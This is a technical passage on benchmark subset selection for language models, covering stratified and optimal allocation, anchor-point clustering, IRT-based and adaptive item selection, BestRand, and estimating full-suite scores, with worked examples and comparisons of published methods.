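Most selection methods estimate a model's score on the full benchmark as Σ wᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is its score on a chosen item and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Simple random sampling draws k items with equal probability and without replacement, and gives each the weight 1/k. This estimate is unbiased and needs no past results. The other methods use subject labels, item text or results from other models to try to reduce the error below that of a random sample of the same size, but some of them don't succeed.

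### Stratified sampling by subject or difficulty

In stratified sampling, the developer splits the suite into groups called strata, such as subjects or bands of difficulty, and draws a separate random sample from each. Let stratum h hold a share W_h of the suite's items. The developer draws n_h of its N_h items, averages their scores, and then adds up the stratum averages, each multiplied by W_h. An item from stratum h therefore has the weight W_h/n_h. The variance of the estimate is

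Σ W_h² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × S_h²/n_h,

where S_h² is the variance of the scores within the stratum. The bracket is the finite-suite correction, which the examples below leave out.

Under proportional allocation, each stratum's share of the n sampled items equals its share of the suite, so n_h = nW_h. All the weights are then equal, and the variance becomes Σ W_hS_h²/n. A simple random sample has this variance plus Σ W_h(μ_h − μ)²/n, where μ_h is the stratum's average score and μ the suite's. Proportional allocation removes this second term, which comes from differences between strata, so it helps only if the strata have different average scores.

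Under optimal, or Neyman, allocation, the number of items drawn from stratum h, n_h, is proportional to W_hS_h. Here W_h is the stratum's share of all items and S_h is the standard deviation of its scores, so strata with more varied scores get more items. The variance of the estimated mean score falls to (Σ W_hS_h)²/n, where n is the total number of items drawn. If the cost per item differs between strata, the developer also divides each W_hS_h by the square root of that cost. A stratum whose items cost four times as much as another's then gets half as many items, if the two have equal W_hS_h.

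The next table splits the running example, in which the old version scores 70%, into three difficulty bands.

| Band | Share of suite | Pass rate | Variance within band | Items out of 100, proportional | Items out of 100, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 95% | 0.048 | 50 | 32 |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 0.240 | 30 | 43 |
| Hard | 20% | 22.5% | 0.174 | 20 | 25 |

The variance per item is 0.21 for a simple random sample, 0.131 for a stratified sample with proportional allocation and 0.115 for one with optimal allocation. With 100 items, the standard errors are 4.6, 3.6 and 3.4 points, so most of the gain comes from stratifying rather than from optimal allocation. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports similar results from experiments that grouped items by clustering a model's predictions. In those experiments,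 stratifying could greatly improve efficiency, and optimal allocation sometimes improved on proportional allocation.

That work aimed to save human labels, so the model under test had already answered every item and its predictions could define the strata. A developer building a compact set does not have the new model's answers and has to form strata by difficulty, using the source models' pass rates. These strata will be less accurate for the new model, which reduces the gain but does not bias the estimate, because items are still drawn at random within each stratum.

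Stratifying by subject usually reduces variance less than stratifying by difficulty. If the subjects' average scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, it lowers the variance only from 0.21 to 0.20. Its main benefit is that no subject drops out by chance. Perlitz and colleagues proposed it for HELM in 2023. Polo and colleagues used it as their random baseline on MMLU, taking almost exactly the same number of items from each of the 57 subjects and weighting all items equally. This suited their target, the average of the 57 subject scores. If a suite's score is instead a plain average over items, equal numbers per subject give small subjects too much influence, so the developer has to reweight the items.

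### Allocating items to where versions differ

Proportional stratification only slightly reduces the variance of a paired difference. Suppose the new version scores 3 points higher overall, and the whole gain comes from one fifth of the suite, where it scores 15 points higher. Sampling that fifth and the rest of the suite separately, in proportion to their sizes, lowers the variance of the paired difference only from 0.129 to 0.1255.

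Optimal allocation can do much more, because updates often leave most items alone and change others a great deal. Suppose the two versions disagree on 2.5% of the items in a stable stratum that makes up 80% of the suite, and on 55% in a volatile stratum that makes up the other 20%. The overall disagreement rate is 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.13, as in the running example. If we ignore the average difference within each stratum, the variance of the paired difference there equals the disagreement rate. Proportional sampling then has a variance of 0.13 per item, while optimal allocation has

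(0.8 × √0.025 + 0.2 × √0.55)² = (0.126 + 0.148)² ≈ 0.076.

The volatile fifth gets 0.148/0.275, or 54%, of the sample. With 100 items the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points instead of 3.6. Detecting a 3-point difference with the usual power takes about 660 items instead of 1,130.

The developer now has to reweight the results. Each of the 54 volatile items counts for 0.37% of the estimate, and each of the 46 stable items counts for 1.74%. If the whole gain came from volatile items, an unweighted average would show it as 8 points instead of 3.

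The developer also needs to forecast which items the next change will flip, and can base the forecast on which items or categories tended to flip between past versions. If the forecast is wrong and the versions disagree on 13% of the items in both strata, the 54/46 split has a variance of 0.19 per item, worse than the 0.13 of a simple random sample. An allocation halfway between the two allocations, using 37 volatile items and 63 stable ones, is much safer. Its variance is 0.085 if the forecast holds and 0.146 if disagreement is uniform.

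Earlier work on classifiers had the same difficulty. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) proposed two practical ways to approximate the optimal allocation. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) studied how to learn the variances during sampling and noted that too much exploration makes the sampling almost uniform again. A developer with a response matrix can learn the variances from old results without running more prompts, but only for kinds of change that have happened before.

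Finally, optimal allocation samples fewer items from the stable part of the suite than proportional sampling does. Suppose an update breaks 1% of the stable items. A proportional sample of 100 includes 80 stable items and has a 55% chance of containing at least one broken item. The optimal allocation includes only 46 stable items, which lowers the chance to 37%. Optimal allocation minimises the error of the average difference, which is a different aim from catching a rare behavioural regression in a previously safe area.

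### One representative per cluster

A developer can also group items on which models behave alike and run a single anchor item from each group, instead of sampling at random within groups. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) did this in *Anchor Points* for six classification datasets from GLUE, an early suite of language-understanding tasks. They recorded the probability that each source model gave to the correct answer and converted it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. They defined the distance between two items as one minus the correlation of their log-odds across the source models. They then chose the anchors with K-medoids clustering, which minimizes the total distance from every item to its nearest anchor.

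An anchor's weight is its cluster's share of the suite. The new model's score is the weighted average of the probabilities it gives to the correct answers on the anchors. Across 87 combinations of model and prompt, 1 to 30 anchors ranked the models better than the same number of items chosen at random or by text similarity. In one case, Vivek and colleagues used 30 anchors to predict how Falcon-7B would classify the other 842 items of a film-review dataset, and 92% of the predictions were right.

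So few items are enough because the source models' results are highly redundant. On these datasets, one to seven underlying patterns could closely reproduce the whole table of probabilities. The method depends on the new model following the same patterns. Vivek and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes fails and that they have only rules of thumb for choosing the source models. Correlations from BERT, an older family of models, carried over poorly to the others.

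Highly correlated items can also differ in difficulty. Suppose three source models assign the correct answer probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 on one item and 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12 on another. In log-odds these are 2, 1, 0 and 0, −1, −2, which are perfectly correlated, so the first item could serve as the anchor for the second. Its score would overstate the second item's by 38 to 46 points. This matters little for ranking models, which was the purpose of the weighted score, but it can bias an estimate of the full-suite score. To predict single items, Vivek and colleagues fitted a regression line from the anchor to each item in its cluster, which corrects for this difference.

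In 2024 Polo and colleagues adapted the idea to larger suites and to ordinary right/wrong scores. They represented each item by the list of its scores across all source models and grouped these lists with K-means. This algorithm assigns each item to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its items and repeats. Each cluster's anchor is the item nearest its centre, and the anchor's weight is again the cluster's share of the suite. Because distances are calculated from the scores themselves, items in a cluster tend to have similar pass rates. In a second version, they clustered the items by their IRT parameters, at most 16 numbers per item, instead of by results from hundreds of models.

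With 100 items per dataset, their best strategies estimated scores to within about 2 points on average, including for models newer than the source models. On MMLU they also tested 40 models fine-tuned for fields such as code, biology or finance. The error rose clearly with the right/wrong clusters but only slightly with the IRT clusters, so they released the IRT anchors as tinyBenchmarks.

A later comparison, in *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025), does not support that choice. It used 382 source models and tested on newer ones. Three ways of choosing 100 items were each combined with the same estimator, gp-IRT, which mixes the weighted average with predictions from the item curves. On MMLU, the mean absolute error was 2.08 points with right/wrong clusters, 2.79 with random items and 3.25 with IRT clusters. The IRT clusters also did worse than random items on HellaSwag, Winogrande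 and ARC. Random items with a plain average had an error of 3.45 on MMLU, so much of the accuracy of tinyBenchmarks may have come from the estimator.

Unequal cluster sizes make comparisons between model versions noisier. Suppose ten large clusters cover half the suite and ninety small ones cover the rest. The anchor for each large cluster then has a weight of 5%, and the anchor for each small one has a weight of 0.56%. If the noise in the answers is independent, a weighted average is only as precise as a plain average over 1/Σwᵢ² items, which here is 36. If some answers flip at random between two versions, comparing them on these 100 anchors may therefore be no more precise than comparing them on 36 equally weighted items.

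### The most informative and the most contested items

With fitted item curves, a developer can choose the items that carry the most Fisher information. Because an item's information depends on the model's ability, the developer has to decide which abilities to design for. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the abilities of the source models and describes two procedures. Both first drop items on which the source models' results hardly vary, then estimate each source model's ability from all the remaining items. The simpler procedure adds up each item's information over all the source models and takes the k items with the largest totals. The other builds the subset one item at a time, each time adding the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors.

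The two procedures can give very different subsets. Suppose nine source models have ability 0 and one has ability 3, and the suite contains many steep items of average difficulty (a = 1.5, b = 0) and many very hard ones (a = 1.5, b = 3). An average item gives a total information of 5.1 across the ten models and a very hard one gives 0.8, so the simpler procedure picks only average items until they run out. After twenty of them, the standard error of ability is 0.30 for the nine models with ability 0 but 1.43 for the model with ability 3. Another average item would lower the sum of the standard errors by 0.10 and a very hard item would lower it by 0.46, so the second procedure adds the hard item. The second procedure is clearly better for a developer whose next model will probably be stronger than most source models.

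Uncertainty in the item curves can also change which items are chosen. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) ranked items by their information, calculated first from the best-fitting item parameters and then as an average over all plausible parameter values. The correlation between the two rankings was +0.28 at the 25th percentile of model ability and −0.40 at the 75th. With the best-fitting parameters, a large fraction of the items had almost no information, especially for the weakest and strongest models. A developer who relies on a single set of fitted values may therefore discard useful items.

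A plain average over the most informative items does not estimate the full-suite score. Vivek and colleagues point out that choosing items that separate models tends to exclude the very easy and the very hard ones, so the subset differs from the suite. Score differences on the subset also differ in size from those on the full suite. The suite from the previous section has equal parts of steep average, flat average and very hard items. If an update raises the model's ability from 0 to 0.2, the score on the steep average items rises by 7.4 points and the full-suite score by only 3.4. The developer has to use the item curves to convert the subset result to the suite's scale.

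DatBench, which selects the items whose results correlate most closely with the total score, can produce a large bias. Ling and colleagues used the average score on its items to estimate the full benchmark score. Across 12 benchmarks and several subset sizes, the mean absolute error was 10.4 points, compared with 2.9 for random items. The error was still 6.5 points with half of each benchmark's items. Sampling noise would be small with that many items, so this error is mostly bias.

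Rubinstein and colleagues choose the items on which source models disagree most, without fitting item curves. They score each item by taking the highest probability that any source model gives to each answer option and adding these up. If all models give the same probabilities, the sum is 1. If an item has four options, one model is 97% sure of A, another is 97% sure of B, and each splits the rest evenly, the sum is 1.96. They keep the items with the largest sums, regardless of subject. Forcing equal numbers from each MMLU subject made the results slightly worse.

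Such a set consists of contested items, so its average score doesn't indicate the full-suite score either. Rubinstein and colleagues instead train a random forest, a standard machine-learning predictor, to map a model's answer probabilities on the chosen items to its full-suite score. With 100 MMLU items, the error was 1.07 points. The same kind of predictor had an error of 1.81 points with random items, while the plain random baseline had an error of 3.45. Most of the improvement over that baseline therefore came from the predictor rather than the selection.

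The method needs many source models. The rank correlation between true and estimated scores was 0.987 with 382 source models, but 0.844 with 30 and 0.652 with three. A plain average over random items, which needs no source models, reached 0.916. The method also needs the model's probabilities for a fixed list of answers, which rules out essays, most agent tasks and many commercial interfaces. Items that distinguish models in a broad collection may not be the ones on which two successive versions of one model differ.

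### Searching among random subsets

A developer can also draw many random subsets and keep the one that would have worked best for known models, as Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues did in 2024 for metabench. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) reports that they first dropped items with almost no variation between models, items that were too easy and items that correlated weakly with the total score. According to Rubinstein and colleagues, the metabench team then drew many random candidate subsets. For each one, they fitted a regression from the subset score to the full-suite score on the source models and measured its error on separate validation models. They kept the candidate with the smallest error and then filtered the items by Fisher information.

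In Rubinstein and colleagues' comparison, metabench had an error of 2.08 points on MMLU with 150 items. Their random baseline had an error of 3.45 with 100 items, which suggests an error of about 2.8 with 150. On HellaSwag, metabench had an error of 0.80 with 450 items, against roughly 1.3 for the same number of random items. The winning candidate's validation error is too optimistic, because the best of many candidates owes part of its low error to chance on those particular models. An unbiased error estimate needs a third group of models that were not used in the search.

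BestRand, which Ling and colleagues proposed in November 2026, is a simpler search, and they derived it from a theory of why random subsets sometimes fail. They look at the errors that M models have on one random subset of k items out of N. As a simplification, they let every model's scores have the same variance σ² across items and every pair of models the same correlation ρ. For subsets that are not too small, the errors are then roughly normal. The average error over all the models, the common shift, has the standard deviation

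s = √((N − k)/[k(N − 1)]) × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

Adding models shrinks only the last term, so s never falls to zero if ρ is positive. On the 50 benchmarks where Ling and colleagues checked their assumptions, an average of 99.4% of model pairs were positively correlated. They attribute this to shared architectures, overlapping training data and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

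An average of absolute errors is never smaller than the absolute value of the average error. The mean absolute error of a subset is therefore at least as large as its common shift, and the chance that it exceeds a threshold t is at least about 2Φ(−t/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the common shift happens to be close to zero, only the models' individual errors remain. With many models their average size is close to

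√(2/π) × √((N − k)/[k(N − 1)]) × σ × √(1 − ρ).

A normally distributed shift is most often near zero, so the most common error is not far above this value. The running example has 100 items drawn from 5,000, a score variance of 0.21, a correlation of 0.5 and 20 models. The most common error is about 2.9 points and the average is 3.6, but at least one subset in twenty has an error above 6.4 points. A developer who draws a subset once and uses it for a year cannot tell from the draw alone whether it is one of these.

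BestRand looks for a subset with a small common shift, in four steps:

1. Draw a random pool of four times as many items as the subset will hold, or the whole suite if it is smaller than that, and run five probe models on the pool.
2. Calculate each probe model's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of the required size from the pool. For each subset, calculate the five probe averages and add up their squared distances from the pool averages.
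4. Keep the subset with the smallest sum, run all later models on it and report their plain average scores, with equal weights.

Choosing a subset of 100 items takes 2,000 runs (5 probes on 400 items each), compared with 25,000 if the probes were run on all 5,000 items. Drawing more candidates requires no more runs, since the probe results can be reused. The gains from more candidates or a larger pool level off quickly.

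How well this works depends on R², the share of the variation in item difficulty that the probe models' scores explain. If the subset matched the full suite's probe averages exactly, the standard deviation of the common shift would fall from s to s√(1 − R²). With R² = 0.75, it would halve, from 3.3 points to 1.6. But the pool is a random sample, and matching the subset to it cannot correct the pool's sampling error. With a pool of 400 items, even a perfect match would lower the standard deviation only to about 2.1 points. A developer who already has a response matrix can do better by matching the averages over the whole suite, without running the probe models again.

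Ling and colleagues tested this on 70 benchmarks with subsets of 2% to 50% of the items. The methods that use past results all drew them from the same five source models. The table shows the mean absolute error in points, averaged over benchmarks and subset sizes.

| Method | 44 text benchmarks | 16 multimodal benchmarks | 10 agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 2.92 | 2.87 | 5.43 |
| ZipBench | 3.23 | 3.19 | 6.01 |
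| Random | 3.47 | 3.24 | 6.14 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.65 | 3.40 | 6.27 |
| Anchor Points | 6.52 | 6.53 | 8.26 |

ZipBench adds synthetic models to the few real source models, then clusters IRT parameters. The agent figures are high partly because these suites are small. For example, 2% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench is about two tasks.

BestRand's advantage over random sampling is consistent but modest. With 2% of the text items, it reduces the error from 7.37 points to 6.27, about as much as sampling 38% more items at random would. The reduction varies considerably between suites, and at this size it was 32% on HellaSwag but only 3% on GPQA. A better reason to use BestRand is that it reduces the risk of a bad draw by more, which matters because a developer usually draws a fixed subset only once. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the standard deviation of the error across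 repeated draws of 20% of the items fell by 59%.

The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage because they were designed for more source models. Five models can produce only 32 patterns of right and wrong answers on an item, too few to define a hundred clusters. In this test, tinyBenchmarks also fitted ten dimensions of ability to five models. When Ling and colleagues supplied up to 1,000 source models on 12 of the benchmarks, the methods that learn from past results improved, and BestRand was only about as accurate as the best of them. The table is therefore a good guide for a new internal suite with a handful of past runs, but not for a public benchmark with hundreds of recorded models. Anchor Points also did poorly for another reason. With half of the text items, its error was still 4.72 points, against 1.05 for random items, which suggests the kind of bias that arises when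 perfectly correlated items differ in difficulty.

Methods that choose items from their text alone did worse than random selection. On the 12 benchmarks where Ling and colleagues compared 15 alternatives, four such methods had average errors of 5.1 to 5.8 points, against 2.9 for random items and 2.5 for BestRand. Choosing items with varied wording evidently does not ensure the right mix of difficulty.

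When a suite reports several scores per item, such as success and efficiency, the developer can include all of them in the matching step. On a driving benchmark with four scores, a subset of half the routes had an average error of 1.47 when matched on all four scores and 1.89 when matched on the success rate alone. Both subsets estimated the success rate about equally well.

BestRand is designed to estimate single scores accurately. The error it reduces is a shift shared by the models, which largely cancels anyway when two models are compared on the same items. Consistent with this, Ling and colleagues found that BestRand ranked models about as well as random subsets did. The average rank correlation with the full-suite ranking was 0.922 for BestRand and 0.921 for random subsets on text benchmarks, 0.917 and 0.919 on multimodal ones, and 0.870 for both on agent ones. A developer who wants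 to know whether version B beats version A should therefore not expect the full improvement shown in the table.

Using earlier versions of the same model as probes may recover some of it. A subset that matches each version's average also matches the differences between them, so it has the right balance of items that past updates improved and worsened. This helps the next comparison to the extent that the new update changes the same items. If past differences explain 10% of the variance of the new difference, perfect matching lowers the standard error of the difference by only 5%. Optimal allocation in the example with the volatile fifth lowers it by 24% if the forecast is right.

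## Choosing items one at a time during the test

A fixed subset gives every model the same items, including some that are far too easy or too hard for it. Computerised adaptive testing, which nursing and medical licensing exams use, chooses each item in the light of the answers so far. It runs as a loop:

1. Start from a prior for the model's ability, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
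2. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused item at the current ability estimate, and run the item with the most.
3. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far, holding the item curves fixed.
4. Stop if the test has reached its budget or the standard error has fallen below a target. Otherwise return to step 2.

### Five steps under the Rasch model

Under the Rasch model, where an item's information is simply P(1 − P), the rule picks the unused item whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate. The new estimate is the θ that solves

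Σ(x − P) = θ,

where the sum runs over the items answered so far and the right-hand side comes from the prior. Its standard error is about 1/√(1 + ΣP(1 − P)). Suppose the suite has one item at every tenth of a unit of difficulty.

| Step | Difficulty of item | Result | Ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0 | pass | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.4 | pass | 0.74 | 0.83 |
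| 3 | 0.7 | fail | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.5 | pass | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.8 | fail | 0.49 | 0.67 |

A standard error of 0.30 requires a total information of 11.1. The prior supplies 1 and each item at most 0.25, so the test needs at least 41 items. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,815 medical exam questions, with item curves fitted to the answers of more than 40,000 students. The adaptive test stopped at a standard error of 0.30 and needed a similar number of items, about 37, or 1.3% of the questions. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from all the questions. But the models ranged from half a billion to over 120 billion parameters, and ranking such different models is much easier than separating two close versions.

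How many fewer answers an adaptive test needs depends on how well the items in the alternative test suit the model. If difficulties are spread evenly between −3 and 3, a test of random items needs about 68 answers to reach the same standard error for a model with ability 0.5, and about 98 for a model with ability 2.5. A fixed set of items with difficulties near 0.5 needs about as many answers as the adaptive test for the first model, but about 96 for the second. Adaptive selection is therefore most useful when the developer doesn't know the model's ability in advance.

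### Fluid Benchmarking

Ability changes most while a model is still in training. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) studied six training runs of models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters. They tested 61 to 94 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from each run on six public suites. For each suite, they fitted a two-parameter item response model to the results of 102 source models.

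The two main measures are rank distance and total variation. Rank distance is the difference between a model's predicted rank on one suite and its rank on another suite that tests the same skill. Total variation is the sum of the step-to-step changes along a training curve divided by the overall change, so a smooth curve has a low value. Two baselines with random items separate the effect of item selection from the effect of the ability estimate.

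| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 100 items | Total variation, 10 items | Total variation, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Random items, ability estimate | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive items, ability estimate | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

With 100 items, most of the improvement in rank distance came from estimating ability, and most of the improvement in smoothness came from adaptive selection. The fixed tinyBenchmarks set of 100 items had a rank distance of 9.8, nearly as good, but its training curves, with a total variation of 30.5, were rougher than those from random items. Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled items, with an average of 0.01 in a test of 100 MMLU items, compared with 0.75 for a random draw.

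These results come from conditions that favour adaptive testing, since the checkpoints range from near-random guessing to full strength. Part of the smoothness may also come from pairing, because every test starts with the same item and neighbouring checkpoints that answer alike will then get many of the same items.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that all items that no source model solved get the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than every source model soon reaches these items, which the fit does not distinguish by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore advise refitting the item curves regularly with newer models.

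### Stopping at a target precision

Hofmann and colleagues also report results for stopping the test at a fixed standard error instead of a fixed length. In one training run, the test needed about 20 HellaSwag items at the beginning of training and over 80 midway. This rule aims for equal precision at every stage, but the formula can underestimate the standard error.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* presents ATLAS, a system that stops testing a model when the standard error of its ability estimate falls to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, after at least 30 items and at most 500. On five public suites, it used between 30 and 89 items on average. A standard error of 0.1 should mean an average error of about 0.08. At that setting, ability estimates differed from those based on the whole item bank by an average of 0.06 on TruthfulQA and 0.08 on ARC, but by 0.15 to 0.16 on the other three suites. Some of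 the excess may come from models that reached the 500-item limit before the target standard error, and some from the different estimation method used for the whole bank. But the standard error formula also treats the fitted curves as exact. Choosing the items with the highest estimated information favours items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance, which makes the calculated standard error too small.

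A precise ability estimate does not guarantee a precise score. On GSM8K, the score that ATLAS reconstructed from about 70 items was off by 3.9 points on average, compared with 2.6 for 100 random items. On HellaSwag, ATLAS had the smaller error, at 2.0 points from 41 items compared with 2.4 from 100 random ones.

A developer comparing two versions of a model should stop testing when the standard error of the difference between them falls to a preset target. Stopping as soon as the difference looks significant is a mistake, because checking after every item raises the probability of a false positive.

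### Selecting items for several abilities

With several abilities, the information about a model is a matrix I. Each answered item adds P(1 − P)αα′ to it, where α is the item's list of loadings. The inverse of I approximates the variances and covariances of the ability estimates. D-optimal selection picks the unused item with the largest value of

P(1 − P) α′I⁻¹α.

Running an item multiplies the determinant of I by one plus this quantity. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible abilities, so the rule picks the item that shrinks this region most.

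Suppose a test has collected 8 units of information about coding ability and 2 about legal knowledge, with no overlap. One item loads only on coding, with a loading of 1.5, and another only on law, with a loading of 1. The model has a 50% chance of answering each correctly. The coding item carries more information in total (0.56 against 0.25), but its value under the rule is 0.25 × 1.5²/8 = 0.07, while the legal item's is 0.25 × 1²/2 = 0.125. The rule picks the legal item because the test has collected less information about legal knowledge.

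Other rules summarise the matrix differently. Lee and Li (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing*, study A-optimal selection, which minimises the sum of the variances. Their weighted version prioritises the abilities the tester wants to measure over nuisance abilities, which affect the answers but are not the target. They also prove that the usual standard errors remain valid in long tests even though the choice of each item depends on earlier answers. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses V-optimal selection, an approach from experimental design that aims to make predictions precise. This is closer to what a developer needs when estimating the full-suite score.

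Whether extra dimensions help depends on the data. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with multidimensional models than with one ability per suite. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports the opposite for a single production agent, on which D-optimal selection was more accurate than the Rasch version at every test length.

### Predicting difficulty from an item's text

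An adaptive test needs item curves before it starts. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that new and safety-critical suites may not have them. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, predict a new item's difficulty from its text instead of running source models on it. They give the question and a short description of its dataset to Llama-3-8B, which represents the text as 4,096 numbers. The predicted difficulty is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights fitted to the response matrix. They call this amortised calibration because one fit is reused for all later items.

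Their data covered 172 models and 22 datasets from HELM. Predicted difficulties explained the models' results about as well as separately estimated ones. They also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. For each question, they generated 64 candidates and kept the one whose predicted difficulty was closest to the target. For eight models left out of the calibration, abilities measured on the generated questions correlated at 0.81 with those measured on AIR-Bench, the safety suite the questions imitate.

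Truong and colleagues simulated 200 test takers and gave each either random or adaptively chosen questions. Adaptive selection reached the target reliability of 95% with 53% fewer questions on average, and up to 86% fewer. The simulated answers followed the Rasch model exactly, so these savings assume that the item curves are right. Where the saving was 86%, the average random question must have provided only about a seventh as much information as the average adaptively chosen one, so most random questions must have been far too easy or too hard.

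Errors in predicted difficulty do little harm to item selection, since an item one unit too hard still carries 79% of the maximum information. They do more harm to the ability estimate, which comes out about one unit too low if the predictor rates every item in a test one unit too easy.

### Tailoring the subset to each model

A developer can also adapt the choice of items without an IRT model. TailoredBench, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, chooses anchor items separately for each new model, so that they depend less on source models that behave differently. It works in two rounds:

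1. Cluster the suite using all source models and run the new model on the 10 central items.
2. Find the source models whose results on these 10 items are most like the new model's. Cluster the suite again using only those source models, keep the 10 items as fixed centres and add 10 to 30 more.

To estimate the new model's result on an item it has not run, TailoredBench adjusts its result on the cluster's central item for the difference in difficulty. If the similar source models average 0.8 on the central item and 0.6 on the other, a pass on the central item becomes 1.5 × 1.1/1.3 − 0.5 = 0.77. (The method adds 0.5 to every score before taking ratios, to avoid dividing by zero.)

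Yuan and colleagues compared TailoredBench with random items, Anchor Points and gp-IRT on five suites, using over 300 models. With 20 to 40 items, its mean absolute error was on average 31.4% lower than the best baseline's. With 30 items, the error fell from 4.3 points to 1.8 on HellaSwag, but only from 3.4 to 3.1 on POPE, which tests whether models describe objects that are not in an image. The advantage shrinks as the number of items grows. With 150 HellaSwag items, TailoredBench and gp-IRT both had an error of 1.2 points.

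### When two versions get different items

The ability scale lets a developer compare versions that answered different items. Truong and colleagues used it to compare four versions of GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench. They estimated an ability of 0.79 for the March 2023 version, 0.99 for June 2023, 0.02 for November 2023 and −0.63 for January 2024. Drops this large are easy to detect, but a 3-point gain is much harder to detect when the versions answer different items, because their results are no longer paired.

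Suppose the suite in the running example follows the Rasch model, with difficulties spread evenly between −3 and 3. The scores of 70% and 73% then correspond to abilities of about 1.37 and 1.59. The 13% disagreement rate implies a correlation of about 0.52 between the two versions' residuals on the same item. With 40 items per version, the standard error of the difference is as follows, converted to points on the full suite:

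| Selection | Different items for each version | Same items for both |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 10.1 | 5.7 |
| Items matched to ability, Rasch estimate | 6.0 | 4.2 |

In this example, an adaptive test that gives each version different items is slightly less precise than a paired comparison on random items. In the ATLAS experiments, two models shared 11% to 24% of their items on average. An overlap of 20% would lower the 6.0 points only to 5.7, although two close versions would probably share more items.

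The comparison also depends on the fitted item parameters. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of the new version's items by 0.2 units relative to the old version's items, the new version appears 2.7 points better than it is. This error largely cancels when both versions answer the same items. If they answer different items, the developer also can't list the prompts that the old version passed and the new one failed.

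The simplest remedy is to run the adaptive test on the old version and give the new version the same items. If their abilities differ by only 0.22, these items still provide 99% of the maximum information for the new version, compared with 42% if the new version were two units stronger. A developer who has saved the old version's results on the full suite can instead run the adaptive test on the new version and look up the old version's answers to the same items. The developer should then estimate both abilities from those items alone, so that the shared errors cancel.

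Another remedy is to have every version run a common core of items, with adaptive items added to it. If half of the 40 items are common, the standard error in the example falls from 6.0 points to 5.2. TailoredBench has such a core in its first 10 items. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with 30 items in total, increasing the core from 10 to 25 items raised the average error only from 2.7 to 2.9 points. The core also helps to check the item parameters. If the core and the other items give very different estimates of the ability difference between two versions, this suggests that the curves are wrong.

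### Delay, bookkeeping and overused items

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that testing in successive rounds takes longer. Forty ten-minute agent tasks take almost seven hours one after another, but ten minutes in parallel on enough machines. Calculating which item to run next is quick by comparison, and ATLAS spent 9 to 76 seconds per model on it. Choosing ten items at a time would reduce the forty rounds to four, and TailoredBench needs only two.

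The testing software also has to store each run's answers, ability estimate and list of used items, and restore them if a task crashes. The developer cannot know in advance which tasks will run or, if the test stops at a target precision, how many. She and Lin deployed a fixed subset for these reasons, even though multidimensional adaptive testing had been more accurate. The fixed subset also let them compare versions question by question.

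Maximum-information selection keeps choosing the same few items, which makes it more likely that developers tune the model to those items or that the items leak into its training data. ATLAS tries to prevent this by choosing at random among the five most informative items at each step, but its tests still overlapped more than random sets would. On HellaSwag, two ATLAS tests shared 11% of their items, while two random sets of 41 items from the bank of 5,600 would share 0.7% on average. Random selection would produce about an 11% overlap if the bank had only 360 items. Test designers can reduce the overlap by choosing among more candidates at each step or by limiting how often any item may appear, but this makes the tests slightly longer.

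## Estimating the full-suite score from the subset

After running the compact set, the developer still has to estimate the full-suite score from the results. A plain average works for a random sample but, as She and Lin also point out, not for items chosen for how informative they are.

Suppose a suite has 600 items, with 200 of each of the three kinds used earlier: steep items of average difficulty (a = 1.5, b = 0), flat items of average difficulty (a = 0.5, b = 0) and steep, very hard items (a = 1.5, b = 3). The steep average items carry the most information about a model of ability 0, so the developer runs 20 of those. The model should pass 50% of them but only 34% of the suite. A model of ability 1 should pass 82% of them and 50% of the suite. The gap doubles from 16 points to 32, so subtracting a constant from the subset score would not correct it for both models.

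### The bias on real tests

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* measured this gap for 103 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Each model answered 400 questions from Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in each of seven languages. The researchers split the questions into 42 groups by language and subject area, with six subject areas per language, and fitted separate item curves to each group. They kept the half of each group that was most informative at ability 0, about 33 questions, and compared each model's accuracy on that half with its accuracy on the whole group.

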